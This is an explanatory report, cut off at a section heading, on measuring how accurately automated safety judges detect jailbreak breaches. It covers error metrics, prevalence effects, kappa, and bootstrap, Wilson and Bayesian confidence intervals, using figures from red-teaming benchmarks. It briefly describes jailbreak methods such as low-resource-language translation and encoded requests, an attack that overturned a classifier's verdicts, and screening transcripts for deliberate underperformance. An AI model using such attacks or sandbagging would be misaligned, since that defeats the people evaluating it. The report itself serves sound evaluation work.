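# How well does a safety judge detect breaches? Error rates, bootstrap confidence intervals and errored cases

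## What a safety judge does and how its mistakes are counted

A safety judge is an automated grader that checks an AI system's response, or a record of its actions, against a safety rule and returns a verdict of breach or no breach. Some judges are classifiers, models trained for this one task, and others are general-purpose language models given grading instructions in a prompt. Both are used mostly in red-teaming, where researchers deliberately attack a system to learn what harmful output it will produce. An attack that gets past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak. The share of responses that the judge flags as breaches is the reported breach rate, which red-teaming papers call the attack success rate.

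People could do this grading, and in small studies they do, but larger evaluations produce too many responses to grade by hand. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used red-teaming benchmark, tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) mentions one attack that may try a single request up to 10,000 times. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) gives cost and scale as the reasons the field has moved to automated judges. Developers face the same problem. *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi) quotes Anthropic's safety documentation for that model, in which an older Claude model graded 1,000 test transcripts for refusals and deliberate underperformance, and a researcher followed up the ones with worrying scores by hand. A person who reads only the flagged transcripts can weed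 out false alarms but cannot find what the grader missed.

The reported rate depends on the judge, sometimes heavily. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani and scored 150 request-model pairs. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found 144 successes (96.0%), while a language model with a scoring rubric found 4 (2.7%). Keyword matching was probably the worse judge here, because on one target model 31 of the 50 responses reviewed merely translated the request back into English. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, disagreement between two judges does not establish which one is wrong. Establishing that requires correct answers from another source.

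### Where the right answers come from

Testing a judge requires a validation set of cases that already have a ground-truth label, which is the answer the test treats as correct. The label is binary, so someone has to decide what counts as a breach. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a breach if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if its code has errors or it adds warnings. Merely discussing the harmful thing does not count. Often the binary label is derived from a finer scale. Schwinn and colleagues had annotators score responses from 1 to 5 and counted everything from 3 ("partial compliance") upwards as harmful. Raising that threshold to 4 would turn some of a judge's correct flags into false alarms, even if the judge stayed the same.

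Most ground-truth labels come from people, usually by majority vote among three annotators per case. Annotators make mistakes too, which is why Mu prefers the word "agreement" to "correctness" for the match between judge and label. Their labels can also shift towards the verdicts of the judge they are supposed to check. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, a 2026 paper on what automated pipelines discard, an annotator first agreed with a classifier on 86.7% of 98 outputs. A second look at only the 13 outputs on which they had disagreed raised this to 96.9%. Agreement could only go up in that second look, and the paper does not treat the higher figure as evidence of reliability.

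The alternative is to build cases whose answer follows from their construction. Mazeika and colleagues assembled one set of ordinary harmless paragraphs, where every breach verdict is an error by design. Refusal matching got only 28.2% of them right. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, wrote a script that handles customer-support cases correctly, injected a single fault into some of the runs, and so had exact labels for all 400 without asking any annotator. The weak spot of such sets is realism. When a language model ran the same support desk for 60 episodes, all 13 of the failures that the automatic checks could find were of one type, stopping too early, whereas the injected faults spread evenly over six types. (The checks could not detect two of the six.)

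Many papers call this comparison with known labels "calibration". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses "calibration dataset" for human labels paired with a judge's verdicts, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers report the size of that set and how they designed it. In an older sense, calibration is whether a model is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Here the word means only checking yes-or-no verdicts against known labels. A judge's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), a judge's average confidence was only weakly correlated with its agreement with human re-checks across 12 models (0.31, not statistically significant).

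### The two-by-two table and its four metrics

Each scored case, meaning a case with both a usable verdict and a ground-truth label, falls into one of four cells.

| | Judge's verdict: breach | Judge's verdict: no breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground truth: breach** | true positive (TP), a hit | false negative (FN), a miss |
| **Ground truth: no breach** | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN), a correct pass |

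In this report, "positive" means "breach", but some papers use the opposite convention. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) tests a judge that decides whether evidence supports an AI system's account of an event. Its positive verdict is "supported", so a false positive there means the judge accepted an unsupported claim. Comparing false-positive rates across papers therefore requires checking what each paper counts as positive.

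The four metrics differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Metric | Formula | Denominator | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (accuracy) | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | all scored cases | both kinds, mixed together |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | all breach verdicts | false alarms, as a share of what the judge flags |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | all true breaches | misses |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | all true non-breaches | false alarms, as a share of harmless cases |

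A false alarm counts a harmless response as a breach, which makes an attack look stronger, or a model worse, than it is. This is why Mu reports the false-positive rate. If the judge also filters responses before users see them, each false alarm blocks a legitimate answer. A miss counts a real breach as safe, and nobody is likely to check that response again. Schwinn and colleagues warn that a model can appear robust simply because the judge fails to recognize breaches written in that model's style.

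High precision and high recall are each easy to achieve alone. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, notes that a judge can reach high precision by flagging only a small, obvious subset of the unsafe material. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall. One small model in Mohammadi's test nearly did this, flagging 397 of 400 runs for a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 100%. Its F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, still looked good at 0.852 because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

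Recall means little without the false-positive rate on comparable harmless cases. Mohammadi showed a larger model only the customer's request and the final reply, then tested it on four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. The model had no way to detect these faults, but it flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, and flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often.

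### Four judges on the same completions

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 completions (responses to harmful requests) from the *HarmBench* validation set. Three annotators had labelled each completion, and their majority vote served as ground truth. One judge was the dedicated *HarmBench* classifier. The other three, Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, were small open language models given a short grading prompt.

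Gao reports precision, recall and accuracy for all four judges, and the number of hits for the three language models. The full two-by-two tables are not given but can be reconstructed with simple arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B had 47 hits and a recall of 0.174, which fits only a total of 270 breaches. Phi-3.5-mini's 175 hits and recall of 0.648 also give 270. That leaves 326 non-breaches. The classifier's recall of 0.974 means it caught 263 of the 270 breaches, and its precision of 0.835 means it raised 315 flags in all, 52 of them false alarms. The counts below were reconstructed in this way, except for the three published hit counts.

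| Judge | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* classifier | 263 | 7 | 52 | 274 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 95 | 41 | 285 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 223 | 3 | 323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 254 | 2 | 324 |

For the classifier the four metrics come out as follows:

- Agreement = (263 + 274) / 596 = 537 / 596 = 90.1%
- Precision = 263 / (263 + 52) = 263 / 315 = 83.5%
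- Recall = 263 / (263 + 7) = 263 / 270 = 97.4%
- False-positive rate = 52 / (52 + 274) = 52 / 326 = 16.0%

The classifier rarely misses a breach but fairly often flags one where there is none. The language models err the other way, by missing breaches. Qwen2.5-7B has the best precision of the four, 94.0%, but misses 223 of 270 breaches. Qwen2.5-3B misses 254, and its agreement of 57.0% is only slightly above the 54.7% that a judge would reach on this set by answering "no breach" every time.

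A judge's errors change the breach rate it reports. By the human labels, 45.3% of the completions are breaches. For the same completions, the classifier would report 52.9%, Phi-3.5-mini 36.2%, Qwen2.5-7B 8.4% and Qwen2.5-3B 3.0%. Gao writes that the classifier's over-flagging inflates the rate by roughly its false-positive rate. This is slightly imprecise, because the 16.0% false-positive rate applies only to the harmless completions. The 52 false alarms add 8.7 percentage points to the overall rate, and the 7 misses subtract 1.2.

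Gao did not tune the grading prompts, so their wording may explain part of the language models' poor recall. Mazeika and colleagues, who made the *HarmBench* classifier, report 93.2% agreement and 41 errors for it, compared with 59 errors in the reconstructed table. Gao ran a compressed copy of the classifier, but that copy matched the stored original verdicts on 98.7% of items. The difference is about 8 cases, too few to explain the 18 extra errors. Qwen2.5-7B's precision rests on only 3 false alarms, so it could easily have been different on another sample. Confidence intervals estimate how large such differences could be.

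### Why precision depends on how common breaches are

Recall looks only at true breaches, and the false-positive rate only at true non-breaches. Changing the proportion of the two groups, while keeping the cases within each group alike, leaves both rates where they were. Precision mixes the groups, so it moves. With prevalence π (the share of cases that are true breaches), recall r and false-positive rate f,

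precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Take the *HarmBench* classifier's recall of 97.4% and false-positive rate of 16.0% and apply them to 10,000 responses:

| Prevalence | True breaches | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4,500 | 4,383 | 877 | 83.3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 974 | 1,436 | 40.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 97 | 1,579 | 5.8% |

At 1% prevalence, about sixteen of every seventeen flags from the same judge, with the same error rates, are false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B's precision, which was 94.0% on the validation set, would fall to about 16%. When breaches are rare, a small change in the false-positive rate can change precision greatly. In Mohammadi's test, one judge that checked every step of a run raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. If 5% of real traffic were faulty, the judge's precision would be 100% at the observed false-positive rate of zero, but only 55% if the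 true rate were 3.6%, the upper end of the test's 95% interval.

The same effect appears within a single validation set when one class is smaller. The judge in *From Weapons to Events* recognised 96% of the 75 supported events and 96% of the 25 unsupported ones. Its precision was 98.6% for "supported" verdicts but 88.9% for "unsupported" ones, because it wrongly labelled three supported events "unsupported" and only 24 of its "unsupported" verdicts were correct. Agreement also depends on the mix of classes. *CompOrca* (2026), which labels whether responses in a training corpus comply with the request, found 92.0% agreement with human labels on a sample that over-represented the harder class and 97.2% after reweighting to the corpus's real proportions.

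This matters for the *HarmBench* figures because the 45% breach rate reflects how the completions were sampled. Mazeika and colleagues chose completions for human labelling by classifier verdict, taking one flagged and one passed example at a time. That choice also weakens the assumption behind the table above. Sampling by true label would preserve recall and the false-positive rate, whereas sampling by verdict preserves the share of true breaches among the flagged cases and among the passed ones. If the classifier flagged only 10% of a larger pool, and those shares were the same as in the validation set, precision would stay at 83.5%, but recall would drop to about 79% and the false-positive rate to about 2%. Labelling a sample of any new set of responses, including some that the judge passed, would show which calculation is closer to the truth for that set.

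### Cohen's kappa

Because agreement can be high by luck, many papers add Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that subtracts the agreement one would expect if judge and labels were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often the classifier and the human labels each give a verdict of "breach". The *HarmBench* classifier flags 52.9% of the completions, and 45.3% are breaches according to the human labels. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with these rates would agree on "breach" in 0.529 × 0.453 of cases and on "no breach" in 0.471 × 0.547, which adds up to 0.497. Kappa is then (0.901 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497), or 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B has a kappa of 0.06, which describes that judge more fairly than its 57.0% agreement does.

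Kappa is unreliable when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose 99 of 100 cases are breaches and the judge passes exactly one case. If it passes the right one, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. If it passes a different one, agreement is still 98%, but chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa drops to −0.01 because of a single case. For this reason, Gao reports raw agreement instead of kappa for one set of nearly constant labels. Imbalance can also lower kappa when the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. At 1% prevalence, the *HarmBench* classifier's kappa would fall from 0.80 to 0.09.

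## How a bootstrap interval is computed for each metric

If Mazeika and colleagues had labelled a different 596 completions from the same attacks and models, every count in the table of four judges would have been slightly different. A confidence interval puts a range around a metric to allow for this variation. If the study were repeated many times and a 95% interval computed each time, 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. Researchers can rarely repeat the study, so they estimate from one validation set how much the metric would vary across many.

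### The procedure

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed treating the sample as if it were the whole population and drawing new samples from it. The variation among these new samples stands in for the variation among real samples that nobody has collected. For a safety judge it works like this:

1. List the n scored cases, each as a pair made up of its ground-truth label and the judge's verdict. (Cases without a usable verdict need separate treatment.)
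2. Draw n pairs from the list at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases will turn up several times, and about 37% will not turn up at all.
3. Count the four cells of the two-by-two table in this resample and compute the four metrics from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and keep all the results.
5. For each metric, sort the 10,000 values and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are roughly the 250th and the 9,750th value. These are the two ends of the 95% interval.

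For the *HarmBench* classifier, one resample might contain 251 hits, 9 misses, 58 false alarms and 278 correct passes. Its agreement would be 88.8%, its precision 81.2%, its recall 96.5% and its false-positive rate 17.3%, each within 2.5 percentage points of the original value. The next resample would give slightly different values.

Each case's label and verdict have to stay together in step 2. A program that shuffled the two columns separately would roughly preserve the numbers of breaches and flags but destroy the link between labels and verdicts. The classifier's agreement would centre on 49.7%, the chance level from the kappa calculation, and its recall on 52.9%, the share of all completions that it flags.

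Because only the four counts matter, a program can also draw them directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for language-model evaluations, describes the two-by-two table as a single multinomial draw, in which each of the n cases lands in one of four cells with fixed probabilities. Using the observed shares as those probabilities is equivalent to steps 1 to 3, so a reader can bootstrap a published table without the individual cases.

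Using more resamples makes the computed percentiles more precise but adds no information about the judge. Efron mostly used 100 resamples and estimated that 1,000 on one small data set would cost $4 of computer time. With 100, chance in the resampling typically moves each end of the classifier's precision interval by about half a percentage point, compared with less than a tenth of a point with the 10,000 that Bowyer and colleagues use.

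An alternative to step 5 turns the same resamples into a different interval. It assumes that the resampled values differ from the observed value in the same way as the observed value differs from the truth. If resamples fall as much as 17 points below the observed value, the truth could then be 17 points above it. Efron tried this on the median of 13 measurements and got the mirror image of the standard interval, whereas the middle part of the bootstrap distribution nearly matched that interval. For a judge's metrics, the mirrored version can include impossible values, such as a range from 78% to 106% for Qwen2.5-3B's precision.

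### Denominators that change between resamples

Agreement has the simplest interval because its denominator is the same in every resample, all n cases. The number of correct verdicts in a resample follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Efron uses this as his first example and gets the textbook variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed share of correct verdicts.

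The other three metrics have denominators that vary between resamples. The 596 completions include 270 breaches, but a resample will usually contain between 246 and 294, and recall must be calculated with the resample's own count. Dividing by the original 270 would be a mistake and could produce a recall above 100%. Likewise, the false-positive rate is calculated with the resample's count of non-breaches, and precision with its count of flags. Precision tends to have the least stable denominator, since a judge may flag very few completions. Qwen2.5-3B has 18 flags in the original data and roughly 10 to 27 in most resamples.

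A denominator can also be zero. If a judge flagged only 3 of 596 cases, about 5% of resamples would contain no flags, and precision would be 0/0. Some software returns 0 here, which pulls the lower end of the interval down to 0% even though those resamples contain no incorrect flags. Returning 1 can inflate the upper end in the same way. A better approach is to mark the value as undefined, take the percentiles of the remaining resamples and report how many were left out. If more than a handful were left out, the set has too few flags for a bootstrap interval on precision, and the raw count ("2 of 3 flags correct") with a Wilson interval is more informative. With 18 flags, this is rarely a problem, because fewer than one resample in ten million would contain none.

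### The Wilson interval and the 596 completions

Each of the four metrics is a proportion, so its interval can also be calculated with a formula, such as the familiar p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is now the metric's own denominator. Gao gives no intervals for precision or recall, but does give an interval of 54% to 86% for an attack on the classifier that overturned 21 of 30 correct breach verdicts. The familiar formula produces the same interval. It is unreliable when there are few cases or when rates are near 0% or 100%. For example, it gives an upper limit of 103% for Qwen2.5-3B, which had 16 correct flags out of 18.

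The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the observed one. It keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed proportion, and it computes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with z = 1.96,

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

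The extra terms shift the centre of the interval towards 50%, an effect that is strong for small n and fades almost to nothing as n grows. For the classifier's recall, p is 263/270 and n is 270. The centre is 96.7%, slightly below the observed 97.4%, and the interval extends 2.0 points either way, from 94.7% to 98.7%.

The table shows the intervals from applying both methods to the counts reconstructed from Gao. The bootstrap column gives the approximate values that the results would converge to with a very large number of resamples of all 596 cases.

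| Judge | Metric | Count | Value | Bootstrap 95% | Wilson 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* classifier | Agreement | 537 of 596 | 90.1% | 88–92% | 87–92% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | Recall | 263 of 270 | 97.4% | 95–99% | 95–99% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | False-positive rate | 52 of 326 | 16.0% | 12–20% | 12–20% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | Precision | 263 of 315 | 83.5% | 79–87% | 79–87% |
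| Phi-3.5-mini | Precision | 175 of 216 | 81.0% | 76–86% | 75–86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Precision | 47 of 50 | 94.0% | 87–100% | 84–98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Precision | 16 of 18 | 88.9% | 72–100% | 67–97% |

For the classifier the two methods agree to within about a percentage point. They part ways for the two Qwen judges, whose precision rests on 3 and 2 false alarms. A resample can easily miss all of them, which happens about 5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 13% for Qwen2.5-3B. Either share is above 2.5%, so the upper end of both bootstrap intervals is 100%, a precision that the data already rule out, because each judge has raised false alarms. (A judge with no errors at all gets a bootstrap interval of zero width.)

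These figures don't show which Qwen judge has the better precision. Qwen2.5-7B leads by 94.0% to 88.9%, but with one fewer false alarm, Qwen2.5-3B would have had 16 correct flags out of 17, or 94.1%. Recall is easier to compare because it is measured on 270 breaches for each judge, and the Wilson intervals, 13% to 22% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4% to 9% for Qwen2.5-3B, do not overlap.

The formula is quicker than 10,000 resamples and always gives the same answer, so there seems to be little reason to bootstrap a single proportion from unrelated cases. The bootstrap is useful for metrics that are not simple proportions, such as F1 and kappa, and because the resampling can match how the cases were collected.

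### BCa, which adjusts the percentiles

The percentile method always takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled values. A refinement called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) picks different percentiles when those values are lopsided. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) surveys BCa and three other methods meant to improve greatly on intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors".

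BCa starts from the bootstrap distribution, so it does not assume a bell curve, and then makes two adjustments. The bias correction, z₀, depends on how many resampled values fall below the original estimate. In an example by Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, only 37.2% of 2,000 resamples did so, where one would expect about half. The acceleration, a, allows for a standard error that changes with the true value, as it does for a proportion, which varies less near 100% than near 50%. It comes from leaving out one case at a time and seeing how far the metric moves. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the lower percentile is

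Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) ),

and the upper one has +1.96 in place of −1.96. If z₀ and a are both zero, this gives back 2.5% and 97.5%.

Metrics built from small counts cause a problem for BCa, because many resamples give exactly the original value. Resampling only Qwen2.5-3B's 18 flags gives a lower precision than the original in about 32% of resamples and the same precision in another 29%. With the acceleration left at zero, counting only the lower resamples moves the percentiles to 0.2% and 85%. Counting half of the ties as lower too, as the statistics program MedCalc does, moves them only to 1.7% and 96%. Two programs that compute BCa can therefore give noticeably different intervals on a small set, so a paper that uses BCa should name the software.

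### Resampling breaches and non-breaches separately

Drawing from all the cases at once treats the number of breaches as random, which fits a validation set made by labelling randomly chosen responses. If the set's makers instead decided in advance to include, say, 300 breaches and 100 non-breaches, another set built to the same plan would have the same counts, so each resample should too. Each resample then combines 300 draws from the breaches with 100 from the non-breaches. Efron describes this extension for two independent samples, each resampled at its own size.

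Fixing the number of breaches and non-breaches in every resample hardly affects the intervals for recall and the false-positive rate, but it narrows the one for precision. When the *HarmBench* completions are kept at 270 breaches and 326 non-breaches, the interval for the classifier's precision shrinks from about 8 percentage points wide to about 7. This is only partly an improvement, because the narrower interval describes precision when exactly 45.3% of completions are breaches, so it is of little use to someone working with rare breaches.

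Neither plan fits the *HarmBench* set, because Mazeika and colleagues picked its completions by classifier verdict. Resampling within the two groups they selected from would match their method most closely, though it makes little difference to the width of the intervals for the classifier's own precision and recall. In general, resampling should hold fixed the same groups that the collectors fixed. If a paper does not say how it chose its cases, readers cannot check the interval.

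When collectors deliberately over-sample rare cases, each case also needs a weight. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) compares automated graders on sets of 900 jailbreak responses and had people label about 100 responses from each of two sets. The sample included 40 responses that a reference judge had classified as evasive, 30 it had classified as compliant and only 18 of the many it had classified as refusals. Bin Safi resampled within these groups and weighted each response by the number it represented in the full set. The estimated share of compliant responses was 27.1% in one set, with an interval of 22.0% to 32.2%, and 28.2% in the other, with a much wider interval of 18.8% to 40.8%. In the second set, each sampled refusal represented almost 36 responses, so a few human labels could change the estimate substantially. The weighting made that sample of 89 rated responses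 about as precise as 33 equally weighted ones.

### Resampling whole groups of related cases

Both the Wilson formula and the basic bootstrap treat cases as independent, but red-teaming cases seldom are. Researchers typically wrap one harmful request in several attacks, so the responses share a topic, much of their wording and often the feature that causes the judge's errors. Ten such responses contain less information than ten responses to different requests. As a rough guide, if each cluster has m cases and the correlation between two cases in a cluster is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With nine responses per request and a correlation of 0.2, 900 responses would contain about as much information as 346 independent ones.

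The cluster bootstrap deals with this by drawing whole clusters, with replacement, and taking every case in each cluster along with its label and verdict. Bin Safi had 100 harmful requests, each wrapped in nine kinds of attack, and resampled the 100 requests 10,000 times. If a request was drawn twice, all nine of its responses counted twice. The intervals in that paper are for rates and differences between rates, but intervals for precision and recall are computed the same way. When clusters differ in size, the total number of cases also varies between resamples, so even agreement no longer has a fixed denominator.

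How much the cluster bootstrap widens the interval depends on the data. The 100 requests came from two benchmarks, and the share of responses that were not refusals was 15.4 points higher for one than for the other. The cluster bootstrap gave an interval of 8.2 to 22.6 points for this difference. Treating all 900 responses as unrelated would have given about 8.8 to 22.0, so accounting for shared requests widened the interval by only about a tenth.

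Shared attacks may matter more. In the same set, the reference judge counted 99 of the 100 responses to encoded or scrambled requests as non-refusals, against 52.0% of all responses, and leaving out that attack family lowered the overall rate by 5.9 points. Resampling requests keeps all nine families in every resample, so the interval applies to new requests attacked in these nine ways but not to new attacks. An interval for new attacks would require resampling the families, but nine are too few to reveal much about the variety of attacks that exist. Adding requests would not fix this, so a researcher who wants to generalise to new attacks needs more families.

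The intervals in the table above do not account for any of this. The 596 completions cover many attack methods and source models, and presumably often include several responses to the same request, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

### Comparing two judges on the same cases

Readers often compare two judges by checking whether their intervals overlap. If the intervals do not overlap, the judges very likely differ, but overlap does not show that they are equal. One reason is that two intervals overlap until the gap between the estimates exceeds the sum of their half-widths. The interval for the difference between two independent estimates has a smaller half-width, equal to the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths. If both half-widths are 3 points, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 6 points, but a gap of 4.3 points is enough to indicate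 a difference.

The second reason is that the two judges usually grade the same cases. Some responses are hard for any judge, and a sample with many of them lowers both scores. Bowyer and colleagues explain that these shared effects cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, which makes the comparison more precise if the two sets of results are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, the comparison can become less precise.

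The paired bootstrap uses this by having each entry in the list now hold the label and both judges' verdicts. For each resample, the program computes the metric for both judges and stores the difference. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 10,000 differences. If it excludes zero, the data support a difference between the judges. When cases are related, the program draws whole clusters, still keeping both verdicts with each case.

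Suppose judge A is right on 450 of 500 cases and judge B on 435. Their Wilson intervals for agreement, 87.1% to 92.3% and 83.8% to 89.7%, overlap. Treating the two results as independent gives a difference of 3.0 points with an interval from −1.0 to 6.9, which includes zero, so it doesn't establish that A is better. But suppose both judges were right on 430 cases and both wrong on 45, so that only A was right on 20 and only B on 5. The difference comes entirely from those 25 cases, and the paired interval is about 1.1 to 4.9 points. This interval excludes zero, so the same totals now give convincing evidence that A is better.

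For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, the published figures do not show which completions both judges flagged, so a paired interval for precision cannot be computed. Treating their flags as independent and combining the two Wilson intervals gives a difference of 5 percentage points in the larger model's favour, with an interval from about −8 to +27. Pairing would probably support the larger model's lead most if all 18 of the smaller model's flags were among the larger model's 50. Even then, if three false alarms were scattered at random over those 50 flags, at least two would land among the 18 about 29% of the time. That is too often to treat the lead as established, however the flags actually overlap.

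### What the resamples hold fixed

A bootstrap program reuses the recorded verdicts instead of calling the judge again, so it cannot show how often the judge would give a different verdict on the same response. Bin Safi ran the reference judge three times on every response and found that the verdicts were not unanimous for 12.1% of responses in one set and 9.9% in another. Among responses for which the majority verdict was compliant, the figures were 18% and 14%.

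If the judge's verdicts flip between runs independently for each case, the flips already contribute to the differences between cases that the bootstrap measures, so they don't need to be added separately. They also largely cancel out in a big set. In the first set, the compliance rate from a single pass over all 900 responses varied only between 16.6% and 17.0%. In a subset of 20 or 30 responses, a few flips can visibly change precision or recall, and running the judge several times is the only way to find out how much of the uncertainty comes from the judge itself.

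The interval does not account for changes that shift many verdicts at once, such as a provider updating the model behind an unchanged name or a researcher rewording the grading prompt. Bin Safi measured one such shift. In one grader's original verdicts, 42.3% of responses were non-refusals. The Wilson interval for that share, ignoring clusters, is 39% to 46%. Three later decisions about how to apply the grading rules raised the share to 58.7% on the same responses. One of these decisions was about how to count replies that explain how to prevent the harm instead of how to cause it. Drawing more resamples, or grading more responses under the original rules, would not have revealed this shift.

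The ground-truth labels stay fixed too. If two of three annotators called a response harmful, every resample that includes the response treats it as a definite breach. If the annotators' individual votes were recorded, one can redraw three votes for each case in every resample and take the majority again, so that the interval reflects some of their disagreement. But if all three misread the rule in the same way, the interval won't reflect the mistake, because it doesn't show up as disagreement in their votes.

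## How reliable the intervals are in simulations

A simulation can check how often a method's intervals contain the true recall, because the researcher chooses that value. For a real judge, it is unknown. Suppose the true recall is 90% and each validation set has 50 breaches. For each set, a program gives every breach a 90% chance of being detected and counts the hits. It then builds a 95% interval from that count and records whether the interval contains 90%. After thousands of repeats, the share of intervals that contain the true value is the method's coverage. If the coverage of its 95% intervals is only 85%, the method understates the uncertainty.

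Simulations record the average width of the intervals as well as their coverage, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value but is useless. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) also measures how often an interval extends below 0 or above 1, and how often it has zero width.

### A judge that catches 20 of 20 breaches

The bootstrap fails worst when it produces an interval of zero width. If a judge catches all 20 breaches in a validation set, every resample contains only caught breaches, so recall is always 100% and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. BCa cannot fix this, because it only adjusts which percentiles are used, and every percentile is 100%.

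This happens often with good judges. If the true recall is 95%, the chance of 20 hits in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In all those cases the interval excludes the true recall, so coverage cannot exceed 64%. For a single proportion, coverage can be calculated exactly instead of simulated, because the binomial formula gives the probability of every possible count. The table gives the exact coverage of five methods.

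| Method | 95% interval after 20 of 20 | Coverage if true recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 100–100% | 64% |
| Simple formula, p ± 1.96 standard errors | 100–100% | 64% |
| Wilson | 84–100% | 92% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 84–99.9% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") | 83–100% | 98% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, contains every true rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. Its coverage is never below 95%, but this makes it wider. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all true rates are equally likely. After S hits and F misses, the updated distribution is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

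A perfect score is less likely with more breaches, but the better the judge, the more breaches it takes to make one unlikely. At a true recall of 95%, the chance of a perfect score falls to 8% with 50 breaches and 0.6% with 100. At a true recall of 99%, it is still 37% with 100 breaches.

The false-positive rate has the same problem at 0%. Mohammadi's judge with no false alarms on 100 clean runs would get a bootstrap interval of 0% to 0%. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives the exact upper limit for zero events in N independent trials as 1 − 0.025^(1/N). For N = 100, this is 3.6%, the same as in Mohammadi's interval. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) reports the same bootstrap failure in climate research. It also warns that dropping resamples in which a statistic is undefined has no clear justification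 and may affect coverage, which is another reason not to bootstrap precision when a judge flags only a few cases.

### Average coverage across many true values

A single example might be unusually bad, so Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). They computed intervals by several methods for all 80,000 datasets and repeated the process with five random seeds.

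The simple formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. At 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time, and both methods did worse on smaller sets. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at every size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

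The simulations drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that its intervals average 95% coverage. Wilson had no such advantage, so its good performance is stronger evidence of reliability. Bowyer and colleagues also ran harder tests, with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. In these tests, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, and so too cautious, on small sets, but this error shrank quickly as the sets grew.

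The simple formula and the bootstrap both do better near 50% than near 100%, where a good judge's recall should lie, so averaging over all rates from 0 to 1 also overstates how well they work for such a judge. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated true rates from 50% to 95% with 10 to 250 cases. At a true rate of 95%, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true rate, the simple formula's intervals often covered the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. BCa did better than the percentile bootstrap but still had trouble with small sets and high rates.

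Anglin keeps the interval from collapsing by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling, so that some resamples always contain an error. This "pseudo-count" bootstrap had coverage at or above 95% in every condition Anglin presents, and its intervals were no wider than BCa's.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, similarly found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere, both with synthetic data and with samples from real benchmark results. Arawjo strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 cases.

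### Why coverage jumps around

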